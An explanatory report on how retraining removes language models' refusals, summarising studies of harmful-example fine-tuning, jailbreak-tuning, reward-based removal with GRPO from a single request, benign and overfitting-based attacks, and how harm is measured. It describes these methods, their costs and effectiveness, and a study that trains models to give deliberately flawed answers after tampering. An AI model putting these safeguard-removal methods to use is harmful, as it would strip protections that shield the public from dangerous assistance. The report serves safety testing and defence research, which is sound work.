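# How retraining can make a language model give harmful answers

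## What retraining is and how harmful answers are measured

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most developers train their models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Retraining a finished model changes its weights again. A hospital may retrain a model on its own documents, a hobbyist on fiction, and a malicious user on answers to harmful requests. After retraining, a model may no longer refuse harmful requests that it refused before.

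A language model that refuses harmful requests often stops refusing them after further training. This can happen even when the training is short and has no harmful purpose. Part of the reason is how the model learned to refuse.

### How a model comes to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI, which published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 model family, pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The resulting base model continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with governors,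 executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on examples of requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training often follows. It uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning. Post-training takes less time than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

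Refusal training is sometimes a small part of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 procedure and reports that the procedure uses 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One of the safety datasets supplies 10,957 of those examples and 2,203 of those pairs.

Developers differ in how they teach a model to refuse. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes preference pairs in which a refusal is the better answer and the model's own reply to the unsafe request is the worse one. Refusals written by people worked badly because the model assigned them low probability, and training it to produce them made it refuse too much and lose other skills. Using refusals that the model itself had produced under instruction avoided both problems.

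*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a supervised training stage followed by reinforcement learning, and how the aim of training changed between two generations of models. The older model, o3, was trained to either comply with a request or refuse it. GPT-5 was trained to keep its answer safe while being as helpful as the rules allow, so it may give general guidance and leave out the dangerous detail. Its reward in training was the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so a plainly unsafe answer received a reward of zero however helpful it was. Testers can therefore no longer count an answer from such a model as a failure just because it isn't a refusal.

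### What a training step changes

Supervised training works by reducing a number, the loss. For a request *x* and an example answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, up to the last token *T*, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *θ* stands for the weights and *p* is the probability the model gives to each token, given the request and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.1.

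A gradient step computes, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. This makes the example answer a little more probable and, because the probabilities at each position add up to one, makes the alternatives together less probable. Training on a refusal therefore makes refusing more likely, while training on a harmful answer to the same request makes refusing less likely. Both cases use the same formula as pretraining, so training a refusal away requires no special technique.

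A training step on one example also changes how the model answers other requests, because the same weights serve every request. Refusal training depends on this because no developer can list every harmful request in advance, and harmful fine-tuning benefits from it too. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2, a model from 2023, on harmful examples and found that the loss also fell on harmful examples that were not in the training data.

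Reinforcement learning replaces the example answer with a score. The model writes several answers to a request, and a scoring program or a second model rates them. The update then makes the tokens of the high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert describes two common sources of scores: a reward model trained on people's preferences, and an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Nobody has to write a good answer beforehand, but the model must sometimes produce one for the score to reward. As with the loss, the method works the same way whatever the content, so a score that rises with harmfulness would make harmful answers more probable.

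"Fine-tuning" can refer to all of these stages after pretraining. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as updating a model's parameters, which excludes prompt-only attacks because they leave the weights unchanged. This report uses "fine-tuning" and "retraining" more narrowly, to mean further training of a finished model on new data. Neither term covers a model that complies with a harmful request because it expects further training, since its weights have not changed.

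### Training a few parameters instead of all of them

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction beside it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

*B* is a tall, thin matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, and *γ* is a fixed scaling number. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A *B* with one column and an *A* with one row together hold only 8,192, but their product is still 4,096 by 4,096. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3 and a third of the memory use.

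LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning, and it is not a weak method for the amounts of data common in post-training. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA generally matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold, and in some cases when each training step used a large batch of examples. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it matched full fine-tuning even with the smallest possible adapter, about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion. The company attributes this to how little information a score carries, perhaps one bit per answer, which leaves little for the adapter to store.

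Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well, they can change a model's weights in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices the two methods produce and found very different structures. A safeguard that survives one method could therefore fail under the other, so a careful test tries both.

### Four sources of retraining pressure

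Retraining pressure is any further training that makes a model more likely to give harmful answers, whether or not that was the aim. The most direct form is training on examples in which someone asks for something harmful and gets it. In a variant called jailbreak-tuning, the examples also contain a prompt jailbreak, an input written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Training can also reward the model for harmful answers, which requires requests and a way to score the model's responses, but no example answers.

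The other two are harder to spot in a dataset. Training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as poor advice on a single subject, can produce bad behaviour far outside that subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Data with nothing harmful in it can also weaken refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), both ordinary preference training and reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game eroded refusals, but less so in models that had trained on safety-related text at the very end of pretraining.

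Retraining on harmless data does not always make a model give harmful answers. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 only on film-review sentiment, its harmfulness barely changed. Li and colleagues tested newer models and found that purely benign samples could compromise the safety training of instruction-tuned ones. Both results can be true because the models and the data differed. Together they show that knowing the data is harmless is a poor substitute for measuring the model's harmfulness after retraining.

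In practice, a customer's dataset can mix harmful and benign examples. Huang and colleagues describe such a dataset by the share *p* of harmful examples in it, with benign fine-tuning as the case *p* = 0. As they raised *p* step by step, harmfulness increased while accuracy on the customer's own task hardly changed, so a customer who checks only that task would not notice the problem. According to the survey, it is more common for customers to upload harmful material they failed to filter out than to attack the model deliberately.

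### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

Who can retrain a model depends on who holds its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and run it and retrain it by any method without being monitored. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests and filtered hazardous material, especially on biological threats, out of its pretraining data. A downloaded copy includes the effects of both measures, but not a usage policy or a monitoring system. Li and colleagues note that someone can also publish a LoRA adapter that carries unwanted behaviour, and other people may merge it into their own copies without training anything themselves.

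In hosted fine-tuning, the provider trains its own model on the customer's data, keeps the weights and serves the result. OpenAI, for years the usual example, will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. The customer chooses the data but typically has little say in how the training runs. The provider can inspect the upload, alter the training and test the model before deploying it. It also carries more of the blame for a harmful answer, because the answer comes from its own servers. Huang and colleagues consider a customer who poisons a model to get the provider into legal trouble.

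In *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing models under retraining and other tampering, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that defences that act during or after fine-tuning require a provider in control. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be in the model before release.

### Counting harmful answers

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. It depends on two choices that can change it substantially.

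The measured rate of harmful answers depends on the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as a success for the attacker if any of several answers is harmful. If each answer has a chance *p* of being harmful and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that when *p* is 1%, the rate reaches about 60% after 90 attempts, although the model is no more willing to give harmful answers. They also gave 50 harmful requests to an unmodified Llama 2, without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, it failed on none. With 100 answers per request, one judging method counted a failure on half of the requests and another on all 50. A tester who samples the retrained model more often than the original will therefore attribute to retraining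 some harmful answers that result from the extra attempts.

Researchers also have to choose a judge. The crudest kind looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on three models, and the one that translates requests into rarely used languages scored 96.0% with this kind of judge. A stricter judge that looked at content gave the same attack 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 final answers from one model, the output counted as harmful was only the request translated back into English.

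The stricter judge followed the rules of StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

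where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Souly and colleagues checked it against human ratings of 1,361 answers. Phrase-matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average on the 0-to-1 scale; StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. Its weak spot is that "convincing" is not the same as "correct", and a fluent but wrong set of instructions can score well.

A refusal count can be misleading. Suppose a tester gives each of three versions of a model 100 harmful requests and an ordinary knowledge test.

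| Version | Refusals | "Success" by refusal count | Mean StrongREJECT score | Ordinary questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5% | 0.04 | 60% |
| Broken by bad training: prints nonsense | 0 | 100% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Retrained, otherwise intact | 40 | 60% | 0.54 | 59% |

The broken version looks the most dangerous of the three when judged only by refusals, though it could not help anyone do anything. The last column shows utility, a model's performance on ordinary tasks.

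Even with a good judge of harm, researchers need to check that a retrained model is still capable. Hossain and colleagues first searched for the retraining that would raise StrongREJECT scores the most, with no other condition. Under full fine-tuning, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its StrongREJECT score made it look harmful, but it had lost most of the ability that would make it useful to an attacker. For their main results, they therefore kept only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for other tests of ability, because when it fell by 10% or more, four others fell as much in 79–89% of cases. The harm measures agree with each other less well, with correlations between StrongREJECT and three alternatives ranging from 0.54 to 0.71.

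A good judge cannot make up for a badly chosen set of requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a study that reported success rates above 80% for "political activities". OpenAI's policy prohibited this category at the time, but the test requests were often not harmful, and a model that answers harmless requests has not failed.

The effect of retraining is the difference between a model's scores before and after it. A static test measures the model's answers with its weights unchanged, while a post-retraining test retrains the model first and then measures its answers. Hossain and colleagues scored Mistral-7B-Instruct at 0.64 before tampering and at up to 0.90 afterwards. A rise to 0.90 from near zero would be much stronger evidence that retraining had removed something.

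## Experiments that train on harmful examples or reward harmful answers

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used ten training examples to undo most of the refusal behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model. They fine-tuned it through OpenAI's hosted service, and also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that fulfilled them, then gave it 330 different harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

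| Model | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples cost less than $0.20, and adding more examples barely changed the result. Llama 2 became more harmful between 10 and 50 examples and then levelled off. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not simply memorised a few bad answers. The researchers also kept the accompanying instructions the same before and after training, which rules out a change of prompt as the cause.

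A judge that is too quick to call an answer harmful would inflate these numbers. Souly and colleagues found that a GPT-4 judge of this kind scored answers about 0.21 higher than human raters did, on a scale from 0 to 1. That bias could explain some of the 88.8%, but not the rise from 1.8% to 88.8%. Counting only answers with the highest rating also leaves out many doubtful cases.

Qi and colleagues also added examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones. With 10 refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1%. With 50 it fell to 26.4%, and with 100 to 23.0%, which was still far higher than before the training. The paper also reports that training on harmless data made models less safe, though by a smaller amount.

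Both models are now several generations old, and the 2023 attacks no longer worked when another team tried them on the hosted services of 2025. The results are still evidence of how easily training can reverse refusals, because developers had used thousands or millions of examples to teach the models to behave safely.

### Adding a jailbreak to the training examples

The other team, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), asked in *Jailbreak-Tuning* whether jailbreak-tuning does more damage than training on plain harmful examples. Their main tests covered seven models on hosted services: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the "mini" version of each; Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash; and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Most runs used 100 harmful examples. A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

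The team compared ten combinations of training and testing. At one end was the untouched model, with and without a jailbreak in the test request. Next came models trained on plain harmful examples, again with and without a jailbreak at test time. The rest were versions of jailbreak-tuning, in which the same kind of addition appeared in both the training examples and the test requests. The additions were of four types:

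- text that sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse;
- a demand for the answer in a cipher or a rarely used language;
- an innocent instruction about style, such as a request for a formal tone;
- a fixed piece of text that has nothing to do with the request.

Jailbreak-tuning of the first type gave the highest StrongREJECT score for nearly every model, at 0.8 or more out of 1. Plain harmful examples gave lower scores that varied more between models; GPT-4o reached only about 0.35. The jailbreak had to be present during training to have its full effect, since training on plain harmful examples and adding the jailbreak afterwards produced only part of it. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in training.

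The effect of the innocent additions is harder to explain. A style instruction alone does not get a model to answer harmful requests, yet adding one to GPT-4o's training examples raised its score from about 0.35 to 0.7 or more. Such additions did not consistently raise the scores of two smaller open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model plays a part, but they cannot fully explain why any addition helps so much.

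The researchers also varied the number of harmful examples and the amount of training for the smaller models. With very little training, no method had much effect, and with a lot of it, every method reached about the same high level of harm. In between, jailbreak-tuning caused more harm than the other methods, and ten harmful examples could be enough to remove refusals almost entirely. Its advantage is therefore mostly that it needs less data and training. A test that retrains a model on plain harmful examples could miss a weakness that a jailbreak-tuning test would find with the same amount of data.

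Murphy and colleagues checked whether the training had damaged the four OpenAI models by giving them 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three of them did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, but GPT-4.1 mini did worse after every kind of fine-tuning. When the answers were in ciphers or rare languages, the models stopped refusing, but their StrongREJECT scores stayed lower than the drop in refusals would suggest, probably because the models wrote worse answers in those forms.

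The paper also reports that in several cases more recent models looked more vulnerable. In the clearest example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible to jailbreak-tuning than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Training only on harmful examples, rather than on data with a small share of them, raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by around 50 percentage points. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by only 10 to 20 points, because that score was already close to the top of the scale.

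This is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on a handful of models, none later than GPT-4.1 from April 2025. StrongREJECT scores are also higher for specific and convincing answers, so a more capable model can score higher once it stops refusing, even if its refusals were no easier to remove. Still, the comparison rules out any assumption that newer models had become resistant by themselves.

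### Rewarding the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning can remove a model's refusals without giving it harmful answers to copy. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers commonly use to make models more helpful and better behaved. The judge that scores the model's answers normally rewards good ones, but the researchers had it reward answers that complied with a harmful request.

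GRPO compares each answer with the group of answers that the model wrote to the same request. For an answer with score *r*ᵢ, the group-relative advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the mean score of the group and *σ* is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread.

Suppose a model writes five limericks and a judge scores them 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8 out of 10. The mean is 20/5 = 4. The differences from the mean are −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4. Their squares add up to 20, and 20/5 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2. Each of the four weaker limericks has an advantage of (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, and the best one has an advantage of (8 − 4)/2 = 2. Training then makes the model more likely to write the best limerick, and a little more likely to write something similar.

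Only the differences between scores within the group matter. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 would give the same advantages. If all five limericks scored 3, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. A rare answer that scores higher than the rest has a large effect, so a model that usually refuses can still learn to comply if its answers vary enough for the judge to score some higher than others. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model helps preserve its other abilities.

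Russinovich and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In the most extreme version, they trained each model on a single request, with no example answer. The request was mild compared with many in the tests and mentioned no violence or illegal activity. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered 93% of the harmful requests in a test called Sorry-Bench, up from 13%.

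The effect spread well beyond the subject of the training request. The original GPT-OSS-20B answered no requests in 25 of Sorry-Bench's 44 topics, while the retrained model answered at least 60% of requests in every topic. One of the other models also rated harmful requests as less harmful after training. The effect spread much less when the team applied the method to an image generator. Training on sexual content raised the rate of harmful images in that category from 56% to nearly 90%, but had smaller and less consistent effects on violent and disturbing images.

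The researchers also ran six tests of ordinary ability and found that scores typically stayed within a few percent of the original. Most did, but some fell much further. For six of the 15 models, the table shows results on the test where each lost the most points after training on one request. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common falsehoods.

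| Model | Sorry-Bench | StrongREJECT | Largest loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13% → 93% | 0% → 46% | IFEval, 69% → 56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% → 84% | 1% → 55% | TruthfulQA, 61% → 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% → 76% | 18% → 64% | IFEval, 79% → 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% → 98% | 2% → 72% | TruthfulQA, 55% → 51% |
| Qwen3 14B | 47% → 97% | 12% → 64% | GSM8K, 92% → 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 70% → 97% | 34% → 65% | IFEval, 59% → 25% |

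Six of the 15 models, including the DeepSeek model in the last row, answered at least half of the Sorry-Bench requests before retraining. Their high final scores are weak evidence of how well refusals survive training, because there were few refusals to remove. The results for GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are better evidence.

The team compared methods by multiplying each model's attack success rate by the share of utility it kept. Training on one request averaged 79%, and training on a larger set of requests averaged 81%. Two methods that edit or prune the weights without any training averaged 69% and 58%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight editing, because the researchers used edited models that other people had published, and some of those were badly damaged.

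Microsoft, where the researchers work, wrote in its own account that current safety training reduces harmful answers in many real deployments and that it was not calling such training ineffective. It advises teams that adapt a model to run safety tests alongside the usual tests of ability.

### Why two tests of the same model disagree

GPT-OSS-20B scored 93% on SORRY-Bench after training but only 46% on StrongREJECT. The two tests use different kinds of requests. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) designed SORRY-Bench to cover everything a developer might choose to restrict, so it includes relatively mild topics such as legal advice, which most of the models they tested gave freely. StrongREJECT's 313 requests come from six categories that all the major providers prohibit.

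Sorry-Bench and StrongREJECT also score answers differently. Sorry-Bench gives each answer a yes or no, based on whether it contains substantial content that helps with the request. A warning or an apology at the start makes no difference. StrongREJECT gives partial credit. If a model answers every request, but every answer gets 3 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing, both ratings become 0.5 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the StrongREJECT score is also 0.5. The same model could score 100% on Sorry-Bench.

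A result of 46% could therefore mean that the model still refuses about half of the more serious requests, or that it answers nearly all of them poorly. The second seems more likely, because GPT-OSS-20B's scores rose from almost zero to between 91% and 96% on three other collections of harmful requests, AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. When the researchers trained it on a larger set of requests, its StrongREJECT score rose to 61% while its Sorry-Bench score hardly changed. This suggests that one request was enough to stop most refusals, and that the extra requests made the answers more detailed or convincing.

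High scores on those three tests should be read with care, because the same safety classifier labeled the answers in all of them, and it can misclassify a broken model as a harmful one. One published, weight-edited copy of Mistral's Ministral 3 14B scored 24.5% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, and under 2% on GSM8K. The classifier still labeled 85% to 90% of the copy's answers as harmful, while the copy scored 0% on Sorry-Bench and 0.8% on StrongREJECT.

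Sorry-Bench can fail in the same way. Pruning cut DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B's score on GSM8K from 84% to 1%, but the pruned model still scored 81% on Sorry-Bench, compared with 10% on StrongREJECT. GPT-OSS-20B kept its mathematical ability, so this kind of damage doesn't explain its 93% on Sorry-Bench.

After training on one request, all 15 models scored lower on StrongREJECT (46% to 72%) than on Sorry-Bench (76% to 98%). Sorry-Bench is the better measure of whether a model still refuses, while StrongREJECT is the better measure of how much an attacker might get out of the answers. StrongREJECT scores still depend on how good the answers look to a judge.

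### Rewards compared with examples

Russinovich and colleagues compared their method with direct changes to the weights. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead compared rewarding harmful answers with training on harmful examples. They used each method to train three open-weight models on the same harmful requests. Both methods ran on the same hardware and took under an hour.

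The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used three strengths of training on examples, because stronger training removes more refusals but does more damage. The first column of results shows the share of StrongREJECT's requests that the model answered harmfully, according to a separate classifier. The last column shows accuracy on WMDP-evil, a set of questions that require specialist knowledge. The researchers rewrote each question to give it an openly malicious purpose.

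| Training | Harmful answers | GSM8K | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 15% |
| Examples, weak | 30% | 88% | 30% |
| Examples, medium | 66% | 33% | 52% |
| Examples, strong | 68% | 49% | 12% |
| Reward | 79% | 89% | 65% |

Training on examples produced either a model that still refused most requests or one that had lost much of its mathematical ability. Training with a reward removed more refusals and preserved mathematical ability. The other two models showed the same pattern, although the gap was smaller in some cases.

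Training on harmful examples may not always do more damage than rewarding harmful answers. Some of the damage may come from the particular answers in the dataset, because a model that copies answers also picks up their faults. Rewards avoid this problem because the model learns from text it has written itself. Murphy and colleagues trained on examples, and three of their four OpenAI models kept their MMLU scores.

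Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, also succeeded with reward-based removal, retraining GPT-OSS-20B through a commercial reinforcement learning service. They estimate that such an attack can cost as little as $20. The model's average harmfulness score rose from 0.2 to 67.7 on AdvBench and from 0.3 to 79.2 on HarmBench. These scores are lower than those Russinovich and colleagues got from the same model, but the two studies used different judges, so the difference may not mean much.

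The reward in that experiment applied only to the model's final answers, but the reasoning the model wrote before answering also changed, from planning a refusal to planning to comply. The retrained model also helped with a software attack, a subject the researchers could not find in their training data.

### Whether the harmful answers are correct

Removing refusals is cheap in all of these experiments, costing between twenty cents and about $50 per model. Whether an attacker gains much from it depends on whether the answers are right, which most of the experiments did not measure. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine this from their StrongREJECT scores. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a second judge when it tests fine-tuned models, because some of their answers have the form of harmful instructions but contain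 no information that a person could act on.

Researchers can measure correctness by using subjects in which anyone can check the answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, which shows that a model can comply fully and still be wrong most of the time. That figure doesn't apply to retraining, however, because GPT-OSS-20B and the reward-trained Qwen2.5-7B both kept their scores on ordinary mathematics.

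The WMDP-evil results are the most direct evidence that retrained models can give correct answers to harmful questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 15% to 65% after training with a reward. The model presumably scored low at first more because it refused to answer than because it didn't know the answers, so the training probably gave access to knowledge it already had. However, answering a specialist question correctly is much easier than writing a long procedure in which every step has to work.

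In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) examined whole procedures and showed that models can comply with harmful requests and still often give incorrect answers. He trained models to behave normally until someone removed their refusals by editing the weights, and from then on to give fluent answers with a critical element wrong. In seven of the eight models, a judge then found a fatal flaw in between 51% and 90% of the answers to hazardous requests. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in models without this training after the same attack. Answers without an identified fatal flaw may still contain other errors, and the judge did not test whether the procedures work.

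Researchers can't easily settle the question by experiment. Murphy and colleagues point out that nobody can try out harmful answers in the real world, and that a public test detailed enough to grade them could serve as instructions for causing harm.

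## Experiments that train on harmless or narrowly flawed data

Most people who retrain a model have a harmless goal, such as better summaries or a certain tone, and their data contains nothing harmful. The retrained model can still refuse fewer harmful requests than before. In some experiments, refusals fall about as much as they do after fine-tuning on harmful data, while in others they hardly change or even become more common.

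### Ordinary instruction data

Qi and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on each collection, and the Llama model also on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset about images. The table shows the share of their 330 harmful requests whose answers got the worst harm rating, before and after retraining.

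| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Every dataset weakened refusals, though far less than 100 harmful examples did. The team followed the official recommendations for Llama 2, so careless training does not explain the result. Less cautious settings generally weakened refusals further. Longer training did not always do so, probably because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

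In both models, the damage was consistently greater for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. Refusal training may have covered those subjects less thoroughly, or the cause may lie in the pretraining data. Either way, a tester who checks only a few subjects could miss much of the damage.

These rates are history, but later teams have used the same datasets on newer models, which makes it possible to compare results.

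### Which harmless examples do the most damage

Alpaca has 52,000 examples, and a few of them could be responsible for most of the harm. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for such examples in Alpaca and Dolly after removing anything openly harmful. Their reasoning starts from a single training step. Suppose a step on a harmless example *z* changes the weights from *θ* to *θ′*. The loss ℓ on a harmful example *z′* then falls by approximately

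$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta \, \nabla\ell(z;\theta) \cdot \nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

where *η* is the size of the step and ∇ℓ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more probable. If they point in opposite directions, the harmful answer becomes less probable.

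The researchers ranked harmless examples by how closely they resembled harmful ones, using gradients in one method and the model's internal state in another. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples and gave it 520 harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13% |
| All of Alpaca | 35% |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by gradient | 67% |
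| 100 Alpaca examples selected by internal state | 71% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 66% |

Training on a selected 0.2% of Alpaca weakened safety more than training on the full dataset, although the team trained less intensively on the full dataset. The selected examples also weakened safety in models that weren't used to select them. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 57% of the time after training on examples selected by internal state, compared with 26% after training on random ones. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 49% and 34%.

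Many of the most damaging examples were lists or mathematics. Training on 100 random list examples led to a 39% rate of harmful answers, and training on 100 random mathematics examples led to 56%. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in their random Alpaca examples as lists, the rate rose from 13% to 56%. The questions stayed the same, so the format itself must matter. One possible reason is that a refusal usually opens with an apology, and training on lists makes a different opening more likely.

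Mathematics is a common subject for fine-tuning, so the team also tested problems from GSM8K. Training on 100 random problems raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 41%, with large differences between runs. Training on the 100 problems that the gradient method ranked as safest raised it to 19%. The model may also have learned less from the safest problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 18.4% to 19.2% with those problems and to 21.0% with the random ones, but the difference between the two results is small enough to be chance.

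In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) identified damaging examples in harmless data without using harmful examples for comparison. They looked for outliers, examples on which a training step has an unusually strong effect. Their first method mostly picked examples with answers only a few words long. After training on these, Llama 2 stopped refusing harmful requests, but its harmful answers were just as short and would have been of little use.

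After a correction for length, training on 100 selected Alpaca examples raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.2 to 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, about as much as training on 100 harmful examples did. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, it was 1.1. General ability fell in both cases. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the model dropped from 5.4 to 3.9 after the selected examples and to 3.6 after the random ones. The random examples reduced general ability at least as much without making the model more harmful, which suggests that a general loss of ability is not enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

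Newer results cast doubt on the idea that a few unusual examples cause the harmful answers. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained every weight of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6% to 76%. When they instead used the ranking method of He and colleagues to pick the 100 examples expected to do the least damage, the rate still rose to 53%.

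### Overfitting to ten harmless examples

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, removed almost all of a model's refusals by training it on ten harmless questions. They first overfit the model, training it so heavily on identical answers that it responded the same way to almost anything. They then trained it on ordinary, helpful answers.

The team tried this on five open-weight models and five from OpenAI, including GPT-4.1. On average, the retrained models gave harmful answers to 94.8% of the requests in AdvBench, compared with 97.3% after training on openly harmful examples. No model scored below 92%. The judge had instructions to separate answers with usable detail from those that merely sounded willing, so the figure doesn't just count missing refusals. But the models tended to repeat themselves when asked follow-up questions, which would make them less useful to an attacker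 than the success rate suggests.

Almost all of the effect depends on the first stage. Without it, the rate for Llama-2-7B was 4.4% instead of 92.6%. The researchers explain this by the size and direction of gradients. A normal model already answers harmless questions helpfully, so training on such answers produces a small gradient and changes little. Once the model has overfitted, the same answers are very different from what it would write, so the gradient is large. It also points in a similar direction to the gradient from harmful examples. Across six versions of Llama-2-7B, the measured similarity was generally higher, and lasted longer, in the more overfitted versions.

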